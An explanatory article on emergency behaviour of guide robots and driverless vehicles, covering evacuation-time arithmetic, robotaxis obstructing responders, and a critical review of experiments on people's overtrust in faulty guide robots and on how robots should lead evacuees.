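# How robots and driverless vehicles should behave during evacuations and emergencies

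## What can a robot or a driverless vehicle do for or to people in an emergency?

Emergency behaviour, for a robot or a driverless vehicle, is what the machine does when people have to leave a place quickly or when emergency responders (police, fire and ambulance crews on duty) have to get there. It has become a practical concern because delivery robots now travel along city pavements, and robotaxis, the driverless cars that carry paying passengers, share the road with fire engines. The machine rarely causes the emergency, but it may be in a corridor or lane that people suddenly need, so emergency behaviour includes standing still.

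A robot or driverless vehicle behaves acceptably in an emergency if it lets evacuees get out and emergency responders get in. These requirements can conflict. For example, a car that makes room for a fire engine by turning into the entrance of a car park may block everyone trying to drive out.

### Guide, obstacle, transport

A guide robot is a mobile robot that leads or directs people to an exit. The standard example is the machine in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), which volunteers followed in a mock fire even after it had blundered. The researchers pictured groups of robots stationed in high-rise buildings to get people moving and point them to the exits, because people often stay put when a fire alarm sounds and sometimes pass a nearby emergency exit to reach the door they came in by.

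A robot can become an obstacle in an emergency even if no evacuation plan includes it. In June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot in Arizona rolled into an active police tactical (SWAT) operation and did not leave (Prada, *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene and Refused to Leave*, 2026). The stakes are higher on the road. On July 8, 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about what it called a clear pattern. It had documented vehicles driving straight into emergency scenes (the areas where responders work), blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency rejected in advance the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

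Transport, carrying people away from danger, is the use with the least experience behind it. The closest concrete example is an everyday one in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, in which a company sends a driverless car to pick up ride-hailing customers inside a mapped boundary. In an evacuation, the same car could pick up people who cannot drive, without putting a driver at risk. But the safe place may lie outside the boundary, and smoke or floodwater may create conditions the car was not designed for. Someone also has to choose the destination. SAE's definition of the driving task excludes that choice, so the software that steers around a fallen tree may have no information about which shelters are open.

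A vehicle can change roles during a single trip. A robotaxi carrying a family away from a wildfire becomes an obstacle to every car behind it if it stops on a two-lane road.

### How long it takes to get out

Fire safety engineers judge an evacuation by comparing two times. Required safe egress time runs from the start of the fire, or other hazard, until everyone is out. Available safe egress time starts at the same moment and ends when conditions become untenable, meaning that smoke, heat or toxic gas would probably leave a person unable to save themselves. The difference is the margin of safety:

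margin = available safe egress time − required safe egress time

CFPA Europe's *Fire safety engineering concerning evacuation from buildings* (2023), a guideline from a federation of fire protection bodies, calls for a positive margin because both times are estimates. Conditions also become untenable well before flames arrive. The guideline suggests a minimum visibility in smoke of 5 metres in small spaces and 10 metres in large ones. About 30% of people turn back when they can see only 3 metres ahead.

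The required time is a sum:

required safe egress time = detection + alarm + delay before movement + walking + queue at the exit

Detection lasts until a sensor or a person notices the fire. The alarm stage takes no time if the detector sets off a general alarm, but two to five minutes if the system first alerts a security room and leaves staff to decide. Engineers call the next stage, the delay before people move, pre-movement or pre-evacuation time. People spend it finding out whether the alarm is real, shutting down machinery, collecting children, locking up money or working out which way to go. They then walk at about 1.2 metres per second if there is no crowd, and may have to queue at the exit.

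The queue at an exit depends on specific flow, the number of people who pass through per second per metre of usable width. CFPA Europe puts the maximum for a doorway at 1.32. The usable width is less than the full opening because people keep about 0.15 metres away from the frame on each side.

In an invented example, an office floor has 100 people, one door 1.2 metres wide, and a farthest desk 36 metres from the door. A detector picks up the fire after 60 seconds, and the general alarm sounds at once. At a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, the longest walk takes 36 ÷ 1.2 = 30 seconds. The door has 0.9 metres of usable width, and each metre passes 1.32 people per second. It therefore passes 1.32 × 0.9 = 1.19 people per second, and 100 people need 84 seconds to get through. The total is 174 seconds, or just under three minutes, before counting any delay.

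*A Pre-Evacuation Database for Use in Egress Simulations*, by Lovreglio, Kuligowski and colleagues, compiles measurements of the delay from 9 fires and 103 drills, covering 13,591 evacuees in 16 countries. The table uses four of the database's averages for office buildings as delays on the invented floor, on the assumption that conditions there become untenable after six minutes.

| Source of the delay figure | Average delay | Required safe egress time | Delay as share of total | Margin |
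|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest office drill (UK) | 28 s | 3 min 22 s | 14% | 2 min 38 s |
| Slowest office drill (Finland) | 2 min 43 s | 5 min 37 s | 48% | 23 s |
| Office fire (Australia) | 5 min 25 s | 8 min 19 s | 65% | −2 min 19 s |
| World Trade Center, 1993 (quicker of two groups) | 11 min 18 s | 14 min 12 s | 80% | −8 min 12 s |

The building, the door and the walk are the same in every row, so only the delay before people start moving determines whether everyone gets out in time. The slower group at the World Trade Center took 28 minutes on average to start moving. Delays were shorter in shops, where the average was between 25 and 43 seconds in seven of the eight store drills in the database.

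All of the office drills had a working alarm and neither of the two office fires did, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of the difference between them comes from the fire being real and how much from the missing alarm. The example also gives everyone the same delay, whereas in practice a few people leave early and the rest follow over a long period. CFPA Europe's method allows for this by working out two cases. For a crowded room, it adds the delay of the first people to move, the walking time and the time in the full queue. For a nearly empty room, it adds the delay of the last people to move and the walking time, with no queue. The designer uses the longer result.

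ISO's technical report *Fire-safety engineering* (2009) concludes from observed behaviour in real and simulated emergencies that what people do before they travel can take up the largest part of escape time. Purser (2003), in *ASET And RSET*, made the same observation and complained that engineers put most of their effort into the travel part, which is easier to calculate.

In the example, a guide robot that made everybody walk 20% faster would save five seconds, while one that got them out of their chairs a minute sooner would save a minute. A robot 0.4 metres wide standing against one side of the door would reduce the usable width from 0.9 to 0.55 metres, allowing for the 0.1 metres of clearance that people keep from obstacles. The queue would then take 138 seconds to clear instead of 84, and the extra 54 seconds would exceed the margin in the second row.

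### Driverless vehicles and the safe stop

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving within set conditions, such as a particular district, range of weather or time of day. A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle run by such a system with no human driver aboard. SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no automation. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver does part of the driving and supervises the rest. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over as long as the system stays within its set conditions. Level 5 has no such limits.

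Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, and there are two usual responses when one meets something it cannot handle. One is remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the vehicle advice or confirmation. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to continue. The automated system does all the driving, which distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving.

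An automated driving system that cannot continue can also stop, entering a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. SAE International gives this state one purpose, reducing the risk of a crash, and allows the vehicle to reach it by stopping in its current path, by driving back to the depot, or by something in between. SAE's document describes practice and imposes no requirements, so it does not tell a developer which of these to choose.

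A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed a standard for deciding whether a stop, such as one in a live traffic lane, counts as "minimal risk". It would rank the possible stopping places, among them the travel lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder and a parking lot. It would also distinguish the best stop a damaged system can manage from the stop expected of an undamaged system in the same car on the same road. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, the system may only be able to halt in the lane. It would still fail the proposed standard, because the car itself could have reached the shoulder. Without such a standard, the term becomes circular, because any stop a system managed would count as minimal risk.

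Even the stricter version is based on the risk around the stopped vehicle. That is mostly sensible in ordinary traffic, since a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. In an emergency, the larger risk may be to someone out of sight, such as a patient in an ambulance three cars back. A wide shoulder is a good place to stop on most days, but it may be the ambulance's only way past a jam.

The same problem arises indoors. In *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) describe freezing as the industry default when robots meet a crowd. They accept that this is safe for a single robot, but argue that several robots frozen in a narrow corridor become obstacles that can set off a jam. In their virtual hotel fire, 56 people each met four robots in a corridor 2.2 metres wide. On average, participants ranked moving out of the way first and freezing third among four behaviours. Each participant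 was alone in the corridor with the robots, so the ranking shows which behaviours people preferred but not how a crowd would flow.

Machines that run the same software also tend to stop or turn at the same time. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), a cluster of Coco delivery robots filled a Chicago pavement at the end of August 2026, and the company blamed a deployment error that made several of them reroute at once as they left their station. The robots only inconvenienced a runner, but the robotaxis that stalled around San Francisco during the blackout of December 2025 left full-sized cars in the way. Remote assistance for a stalled vehicle needs a free worker and a working connection, and both can be scarce in a citywide emergency.

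Stopping can still be the right choice, since a car that keeps creeping forward among firefighters on foot is worse than one that stands still. Whether a stop causes problems depends on where the machine stops and how quickly somebody can get it moving again.

### Overtrust and calibrated trust

An obstacle does harm by being in the way, but a guide robot that moves well can still do harm by leading people to the wrong place. How much harm it does depends on how far they trust it. Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. Calibrated trust means relying on it about as much as its reliability in the situation at hand warrants. The situation is easy to overlook. A robot that has found its way around a hotel for a year has shown that it can navigate the corridors, but this is no evidence that it can locate a fire.

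People can also die because they trust a robot too little. An evacuee who ignores a robot's correct warning about a smoke-filled stairwell is no better off than one who follows a broken robot into it. The Georgia Tech Research Institute team therefore wanted to learn how a robot might show people how much to trust it. Zhou and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think legal liability and the difficulties of trust largely rule out giving robots authority over evacuees, and that designers should aim for machines that keep out of the way. The disagreement depends largely on whether people can tell a good robot guide from a bad one when they have never seen the robot before and have only a few seconds to decide.

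## Do people follow a guide robot that has already gone wrong?

In the best-known test, all 26 participants followed a guide robot during a staged fire, although half of them had watched it go wrong a few minutes earlier. Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li, Robert Allen, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner reported the result in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). In virtual buildings, however, three of the same researchers found that about half of the people who had seen a robot fail in a simulated emergency turned down its help the next time.

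### The mock fire

The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students. According to the slides of Wagner's talk *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, 26 people took part in the main experiment for $10 each, 13 with a robot that guided them well and 13 with one that guided them badly. The researchers did not tell volunteers about the fire beforehand. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* (2016), they told volunteers that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and take a comprehension test. They also said they were testing how well the robot could lead people to a room.

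In Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each volunteer met a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, steered by a hidden researcher. The robot either took an efficient route to the conference room or went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before getting to the right one. The researchers then closed the door, and the volunteer filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article.

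Meanwhile the researchers pumped artificial smoke into the hallway that the volunteer had come through, which set off a smoke alarm. Anyone who opened the conference room door saw the smoke and, in front of it, the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had used on the way in also had exit signs. The volunteer could go where the robot pointed, leave through the familiar doorway or stay in the room.

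All 26 volunteers followed the robot, and few noticed the exit sign. In the questionnaire afterwards, they said they had trusted the robot. Larson reports in *Study shows that when emergencies hit, humans will trust robots with their lives* that some gave its sign as the reason and some said it had seemed like an authority figure. The volunteers rated the emergency low for realism, as Wagner acknowledged in the slides, although their confusion scores changed noticeably.

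The figure of 26 out of 26 people following the robot leaves out four participants. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) put the number who started at 30. According to Ubergizmo (2016), the researchers excluded two of them for unrelated reasons, and two others never left the conference room, even though they heard a smoke alarm.

### When the robot failed more badly

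Sixteen more volunteers took part in three exploratory trials with robots that performed worse. Wagner lists five people in the trial with an immobilised robot and six in the trial with a robot that gave incorrect guidance, which leaves five for the robot that seemed to have broken down.

The broken robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. According to Georgia Tech, people still followed its directions when the smoke came. Volunteers in the main experiment might have taken the robot's two circles in a corridor for a quirk rather than a failure, but volunteers in this trial could hardly have misunderstood being told that it was broken.

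Descriptions of the immobilised robot are harder to reconcile. Wagner summarises the exploratory trials as "Most People Follow the Robot". *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) summarises the same trials as showing that people did not trust a robot that never worked at all, or one that pointed somewhere hopeless. Neither description gives a head count, and a count from a trial of five people would not settle much.

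The robot directed six people to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way in. Larson reported that two went in and two stood beside the robot without evacuating. According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, a majority did not leave the way they had come, so the remaining two presumably did. In a real fire, the two who stood beside the robot might have been no safer than the two who entered the room, since waiting would have delayed their escape.

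The researchers concluded that people would stop following a robot only if it made errors during the emergency itself. This conclusion rests on very few people. For a result of two out of six, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 4% to 78%.

### The virtual mazes

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and sent them through computer-generated office buildings with a single exit. Everyone played two rounds in different buildings and chose before each round whether to have a robot guide.

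An efficient robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. A circuitous robot tried many wrong routes and took 90 seconds. An incorrect robot drove to a corner with no exit in sight and stopped. Each robot behaved the same way in both rounds, but the participants did not know in advance that it would.

The researchers had tried subtler failures in a pilot study but dropped them because people took too long to recognise that the robot was failing. One robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall, and people did not understand that it was stuck.

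In one version of the experiment, participants earned a $1 bonus for a quick exit. The bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds and was gone after 90. The other version simulated an emergency. Participants were told to act as they would in a real one, a clock counted down from 60 seconds, and only those who found the exit in time "survived". A participant who stayed with a robot that took a roundabout route therefore ran out of time.

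| Experiment | Followed after good guidance | Followed after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual building, money at stake | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Virtual building, "survival" at stake | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Physical building, smoke and alarm | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

The virtual rows cover only the second-round choices of people who had accepted the robot in the first round. Others had turned it down before seeing it do anything, including 16 of 106 people when money was at stake and 39 of 129 in the emergency version. Many in the emergency version were reluctant to trust a machine with their lives. In both versions, a robot that eventually found the exit lost about as many followers as one that never did.

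The money version shows that people may follow a robot they do not trust. Of the 42 participants who went back to a bad robot, 20 did not say they trusted it, and curiosity was the most common reason they gave. Others thought poor help was better than none. In the emergency version, choices matched stated trust more closely, but curiosity was still a recurring reason among those who went back. Curiosity could also have played a part in the physical experiment, which likewise recorded whom people followed.

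### Why the results differ

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the different results. If half of the people in the physical building had been inclined to abandon the bad guide, as in the virtual emergency, the probability of all 13 following it would have been one in 8,192. The difference must come from the set-ups, which differed in many ways at once.

The researchers suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of a realistic emergency. In the slides, Wagner proposed that virtual tests may miss the visceral side of trust. Smoke in a corridor is more alarming than a message on a screen, but this explanation fits poorly with the low marks the volunteers gave the fire for realism.

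The robot's earlier failure also had much more serious consequences in the virtual emergency than in the physical building. In the virtual emergency, a bad robot could make a participant lose the round. The instructions had warned that people with a bad robot typically did not survive, and almost everyone who "died" in the first round vowed to survive the second. The volunteers in the physical building lost only a little time on the way to a survey, so they had less reason to hold the failure against the robot.

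The experiments also differed in the task the robot failed at. A reader commenting on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) argued that escorting people to a meeting and guiding them out of a fire are separate functions. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" might do the first badly and the second well, so a fair test would use an emergency both times. The virtual experiment did that, and the share of people who followed the robot fell by about half.

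The difference between the tasks, which the commenter points to, cannot be the whole explanation for the gap, because a mistake in ordinary escorting was enough to put people off in another set of virtual experiments. *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) used a simulated office in which, as in the physical experiment, a robot first led people to a room and then offered guidance in an emergency. Most people stopped following the robot after it made one mistake on the way to the room, unless it made amends with a well-timed apology or promise.

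How people were given the choice may have mattered more. In the mazes, a screen asked them whether they wanted the robot, and they had to answer before they moved. Nobody asked the volunteers in the smoke. After a session in which their assigned task was to follow the robot, they opened a door and saw a lit robot pointing in one direction.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found no evidence that people trusted a physically present robot more than the same sort of robot on a screen. Participants were distinguishing enemy fighters from civilians, not escaping danger, so the result is only indirect evidence about evacuations.

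Robinette and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that realistic emergencies are hard to simulate in either setting, and that it was difficult to say which setting came closer to how people would behave in a real emergency.

### How much 13 out of 13 can prove

The group that matters most is the 13 people who had seen the robot guide badly. A clean sweep in a small group does not mean that everyone in the wider population would do the same. The lowest following rate that fits the result, at the two-sided 95% level, is the rate *p* at which 13 people in a row would follow with a probability of 2.5%:

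*p*¹³ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.025^(1/13) ≈ 0.75

The experiment is therefore compatible with as many as one person in four abandoning the robot. That share could be higher, because two people stayed in the conference room and published accounts do not report whether they had seen the bad guide. If both had, and they count as not following, the result becomes 13 out of 15, and the lower bound on the share of people who follow the robot drops from about 75% to about 60%.

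It is also hard to tell from these numbers whether the robot's blunder had any effect. Everyone followed the good guide, but a small drop with the bad guide could easily have gone unseen. If the blunder had reduced following from 100% to 90%, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance that all 13 people followed the bad guide. The data do rule out a collapse like the one in the virtual emergency.

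The volunteers were not a random sample of the people who might need a guide robot, although these calculations treat them as one. Robinette told Larson that they were mostly college-age and mostly connected with a technical university, and that the team wanted to check the result with a larger sample. A retired couple on the ninth floor of an apartment block might respond differently to a robot in the corridor, and confidence intervals don't account for that possibility.

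### Overtrust, obedience or disbelief

Even a following rate close to 100% would not show why people followed. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, a 2023 paper by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, including Wagner, divides overtrust into two mistakes. A person can underestimate how much harm would come from following a bad recommendation, or how likely the recommendation is to be bad. Someone who correctly guesses that the smoke is fake has nothing to lose by following the robot, and so makes neither mistake.

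The researchers conceded this possibility. According to The Christian Science Monitor, their explanations included the volunteers' knowing that they were in no real danger, young people's readiness to trust technology, politeness towards the robot, and the belief that they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The low realism scores make it quite likely that at least some of the 26 did not believe they were in danger.

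Disbelief in the emergency cannot fully explain why people follow a bad robot, though. The people in the virtual emergency knew they were safe, probably at home in front of a computer, yet about half of them stopped following the bad robot. If disbelief matters, it must remove people's reason to resist the robot, so that something else determines what they do.

The obvious possible explanation is that volunteers were deferring to the experimenter. The researchers had told them to follow the robot, and nobody cancelled the instruction when the alarm went off. Another comment under Schneier's post said the robot could have stood in for the person who gave the order. Washburn and colleagues add that people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one, and volunteering for a robot study already means agreeing to a small request. They cite an experiment in which housewives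 who had answered a telephone survey about household products were twice as likely, three days later, to let a team of men into their homes to go through the cupboards.

People also comply with faulty robots when there is no emergency. In an experiment by Salem and colleagues (2015), which Washburn and colleagues describe, 27 of 40 participants poured orange juice on a plant because a robot in a home asked them to. Participants noticed when the robot malfunctioned, but complied at similar rates whether or not it did. The fire may therefore not be what made the Georgia Tech volunteers so compliant. However, some of those volunteers cited the robot's authority as a reason, and none of Salem's participants did.

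The broken-robot trial is the best evidence that volunteers were not simply obeying the experimenter. The experimenter had told them that the robot did not work, so anyone deferring to the experimenter should have trusted it less. But they then saw the same robot lit up and pointing, and could reasonably have concluded that somebody had fixed it. The dark-room trial also provides some evidence against pure obedience, since two of the six people apparently ignored the robot and walked out the way they had come.

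Volunteers may also have followed the robot because of its emergency sign, which lit up when the alarm sounded. People learn from childhood to follow official emergency signs, including ones they have never seen before, so the volunteers may have trusted whoever put the robot in the building more than the robot itself. One participant in the virtual mazes reported no trust in the robot but some in its programmers. Robinette told Larson that the team wanted to repeat the experiment without the emergency label, which would test this explanation directly.

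It is also unclear whether the followers did anything wrong. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit, while the familiar route led back through a smoke-filled hallway. An unfamiliar exit can be the better choice in that situation. The volunteers also lost nothing by following, so the experiment could not show how soon they would have abandoned a guide that led them into worsening smoke. Following looked plainly unwise only in the dark-room trial, where two people went into the room.

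Every condition included a robot, so we cannot say how many people would have found the back exit in the smoke without one.

Washburn and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on trust or obedience, which is that people may not notice the other exit. They report that only a third of the volunteers noticed the doorway they had come in by. People concentrating on one thing often miss another in plain view. In a well-known experiment, half of the viewers who were counting basketball passes failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk across the screen. A bright, gesturing robot may absorb attention in the same way. People who never notice the other door haven't chosen the robot over it, so this explanation would weaken the claim that people prefer a faulty robot to their own judgement. The safety problem would remain, however, because evacuees would still follow the robot.

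The researchers answered the objection that the robot's failure was too subtle, and partly answered the charge of blind obedience. They acknowledged that the narrow sample, participants' possible disbelief in the danger and their wish to complete the experiment may have influenced the results, and could not rule out any of these. They left the effect of the sign for later work.

### Refusals and later experiments

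No independent team seems to have repeated the 2016 experiment in a physical building by the end of 2026. The closest comparison is an earlier study with the opposite result. Boukas and colleagues (2015) had a robot guide people during a simulated evacuation, and it influenced only about 12% of them to follow it, according to Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*. Wagner knew of no other evacuation experiment outside his own group's research that had tested a physical robot on people. The 2015 study looked at crowd movement, so evacuees could watch one another, whereas the Georgia Tech volunteers met the robot alone. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), from Wagner's group, reports a similar result in simulation, where most people followed a running crowd when they had to choose between it and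 the robot.

People most clearly refused a robot's lead in a study at the University of Nevada, Reno, where Washburn and colleagues asked students in a library to follow a delivery robot and drop off packages. On one route, the robot stopped at a door with a sign warning that it was an emergency exit and an alarm would sound. Nobody opened the door in 14 trials, even when the robot waited there for a minute. All three people who saw the robot nudge the door thought the robot was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it.

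This was not a failed replication, because there was no fire, the robot only beeped, and several participants had no idea what the beeping meant. But opening the door would have had an immediate and embarrassing consequence, unlike following the Georgia Tech robot, and participants saw the faulty behaviour as it happened. In both respects the result agrees with the dark-room trial, where an error during the emergency discouraged some people from following the robot.

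The Nevada team also tested its idea about attention. On another route, the robot stopped beside a similar emergency exit, and the researchers later asked participants whether they had noticed it. They had in 6 of 14 trials when the robot communicated only by sounds, and in none of 6 when it spoke. This finding is suggestive at best, because a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about once in 13 experiments even if speech had no effect.

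Wagner's group has continued to run small experiments with physical robots. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues recorded 14 people during robot-guided evacuations and used the video to build models that predict where an evacuee will move next. Such models help a robot keep its follower with it, but they do not explain why the person follows. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), the group called the influence of several factors speculative, including people's attitudes to automation, the type of emergency and how human the robot looks.

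Holbrook and colleagues designed the most careful attempt to separate trust from obedience, a virtual-reality experiment. A robot takes the participant round a university building, encourages them to explore alone for two minutes, and tells them that any visible exit will work at any time. In the next building it makes two obvious navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks. The robot advises hiding even though there are exits nearby. It then tries to lead the participant towards a distant exit close to the gunman, although other people have just escaped through nearer ones.

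Participants in this design cannot easily claim that they thought they had to follow the robot, and following it looks dangerous. In a comparison group, the robot announces that it is powering down and gives no advice. The team reports that people take the attack seriously and behave much as they did in earlier physical experiments, but the 2023 paper describes the method and does not give the share of participants who followed the robot.

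In the abstract of a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner still concluded that people tend to overtrust robots. The idea has spread beyond his group and is one reason Zhou and colleagues do not want robots to guide people.

The 2016 experiment alone is weak support for such a broad conclusion. Its volunteers had little to fear and good reasons to go along with the experiment, and a guide that everyone follows is useful when it is right. The virtual emergency may be better evidence for caution, although it is usually cited as the counterexample. Its participants had a direct question to answer, had just seen the robot fail and had no experimenter in the room, yet 31 out of 60 chose the same robot again.

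## How should a guide robot lead people, and what makes them follow?

People can only follow a guide robot if they understand where it is sending them, and several early designs did not make this clear. In virtual buildings, far more people followed a robot that travelled with them than one that stood and pointed, although a later trial in a real building casts doubt on this difference. A short message can persuade people who have seen the robot make a mistake to follow it again, even if the message is untrue.

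### Signs, screens and arms

*Assessment of Robot Guidance Modalities Conveying Instructions to Humans in Emergency Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2014) compared six versions of a small wheeled robot in a computer-generated hallway. The bare robot could only turn and swivel. A second version carried a fixed sign identifying it as an emergency guide. The other four had the sign plus a tablet screen, one arm, two arms, or two arms and a screen. Each of 192 online participants watched one version, either close up or far away, give instructions to go left, go forward, turn around and stay put. They then picked the meaning of each instruction from a list.

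*Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities* (2016), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives the close-up results for four of the robots. Equal numbers of people saw each robot at each distance, so the far results can be calculated by subtracting the close-up results from the combined results.

| Robot | Understood close up | Understood far away | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
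| Fixed sign | – | – | 18.0% |
| Bare robot | 40.6% | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| One arm | – | – | 59.4% |
| Screen | 100% | 21.9% | 60.9% |
| Two arms | 82.8% | 59.4% | 71.1% |
| Two arms and a screen | 92.2% | 59.4% | 75.8% |

The screen worked perfectly when people were close enough to read it, but most distant viewers did not realise the robot had one. Two arms were much easier to make out at a distance. The fixed sign may have been worse than no sign because it partly hid the robot's camera, which people used to tell which way the robot was facing.

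People looked for meaning in whatever they could see. They interpreted the bare robot's swivelling as a shake of the head, and its spinning, which meant "stay put", as an instruction to turn around. Some who watched videos of the real robot treated a green light on its base as a signal to go. When people were confused, they tended to guess that they should follow the robot, which could be dangerous if it is lost or broken.

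For the follow-up, the researchers put 48 people, nearly all students, in a room with three of the real robots. The results were close to the online ones, except that understanding of the two-armed robot fell to about 56%. About two-thirds of the drop came from the "turn around" instruction. Participants stood with their backs to a wall and saw no route behind them, so they decided the robot must mean something else. Robinette and colleagues attributed this to the test location, but it could easily happen in a real building, because a guide robot is most useful when it points to an exit people have not noticed. The robot with two arms and a screen did not have this problem in the same spot.

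Neither study tested speech, because the researchers expected an emergency to be too noisy for it, so we have no comparable figure for a robot that gives spoken directions. The studies also measured only whether people understood an instruction, and people who understand an instruction may still not follow it.

### Walking with people or pointing the way

Wagner's 2021 review describes three ways to use guide robots. In the simplest, a robot drives to a fixed spot, such as a corridor junction, and directs people like a traffic officer. In the second, several of these robots direct people from one junction to the next until they reach an exit. In the third, which researchers call shepherding, a single robot accompanies people all the way.

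Robots that stay at junctions do not have to climb stairs or keep pace with anyone, and they can count the people who pass. If one breaks down, evacuees may still notice another. However, they cannot help anyone who gets into difficulty between junctions, and the next robot may be out of sight in smoke or around a bend. A change of route can also confuse people who are walking towards the next robot. A robot that accompanies people avoids these problems, but it has to navigate the building and make sure they are still behind it.

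Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019), compared accompanying people with handing them on from one robot to the next in a virtual office. They recruited 480 people online and assigned 60 to each of eight conditions. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or with a figure-of-eight detour around an office. An emergency then began, with a 40-second timer. In the accompanying condition, the robot waited at the door, led the way to the right, and stopped or came back if the participant did not follow. In the hand-on condition, three robots stood along the same route and pointed. Half of the participants also saw a crowd running to the left. The two exits were equally far away, and neither was in sight.

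| Situation | Followed an accompanying robot | Followed robots handing on |
|---|---|---|
| No detour, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Detour, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No detour, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Detour, crowd going the other way | 12% | 3% |

Accompanying people worked clearly better in every row except the last, where the difference could be due to chance. When the robots handed people on and a crowd was present, nearly nine in ten participants went with the crowd.

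In a real building, by contrast, 95.28% of 112 participants followed robots to a distant, less familiar exit. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm while the unsuspecting participants, some alone and some in groups, were doing a task. According to *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, either a single robot led the way from the task room, or three robots stood along the route and pointed.

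The abstract of the 2023 paper does not give separate following rates for the two strategies, but we can narrow them down. With no more than 112 people, an overall rate of 95.28% can only mean that 101 of 106 followed and five did not. In their separate analysis of the 14 trials where one robot accompanied one person, Nayyar and colleagues report that two people did not follow. If the overall rate includes those trials, at most three people ignored the robots that pointed. That is hard to reconcile with the 73% who ignored them in the virtual office.

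The trials had no crowd running the other way, and a robot had already led the participants to their desks, so they may have felt that following was part of the task. The same doubt applies to the 2016 mock fire, where everyone also followed a stationary robot that pointed. Still, people in the building got out sooner when several robots directed them than when one led them, so the virtual result is not a safe reason to rule out robots at junctions. The time people waited before setting off, which is often the largest part of escape time, did not differ between the two strategies.

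### How many people each strategy can serve

None of these experiments measured how many people a strategy serves per minute, but the following rates allow a rough estimate. In an invented example, the exit is 30 metres from the junction and robots move at 1.2 metres per second. A robot that accompanies people needs 50 seconds for the round trip, so it makes 1.2 trips a minute. Three such robots make 3.6 trips. If each trip is offered to one person and 75% follow, they lead 2.7 people a minute:

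3 robots × 1.2 trips × 0.75 = 2.7 people per minute

Three robots at junctions can direct everyone who passes, but only 27% of those people follow them. They serve more people than the accompanying robots once about ten people a minute are passing (2.7 ÷ 0.27). With a crowd running the other way, the break-even point rises to nearly 100 people a minute, more than the office door in the opening example could let through. This figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single follower out of 60 people. If people follow both kinds of robot equally often, as the trials in the real building suggest they might, the break-even point falls to 3.6 people a minute.

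An accompanying robot can lead several people at once if they leave together, so it suits a ward or a classroom better than a busy corridor where people arrive one after another. If a class of 20 left together and its members decided as the individuals in the virtual office did, an accompanying robot would lead 15 of them in one trip, while robots at junctions would redirect about five.

### Keeping the follower in sight

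A robot that accompanies someone has to make progress towards the exit without disappearing from view. Chen, Meghjani and Prasetyo (2024), in *Robot Guided Evacuation with Viewpoint Constraints*, wrote a planner for a guide drone that balances the two. It marks a point a short distance in front of the person's face and measures the drone's distance from that point, *d*, and from the goal, *g*. It then looks five seconds ahead and chooses the movement with the lowest total cost, which, apart from a small penalty for abrupt movements, is:

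cost = *H* × *d* + (1 − *H* + *T*) × *g* + *P* × *d*

The weight *H* sets the balance:

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 4*d*))

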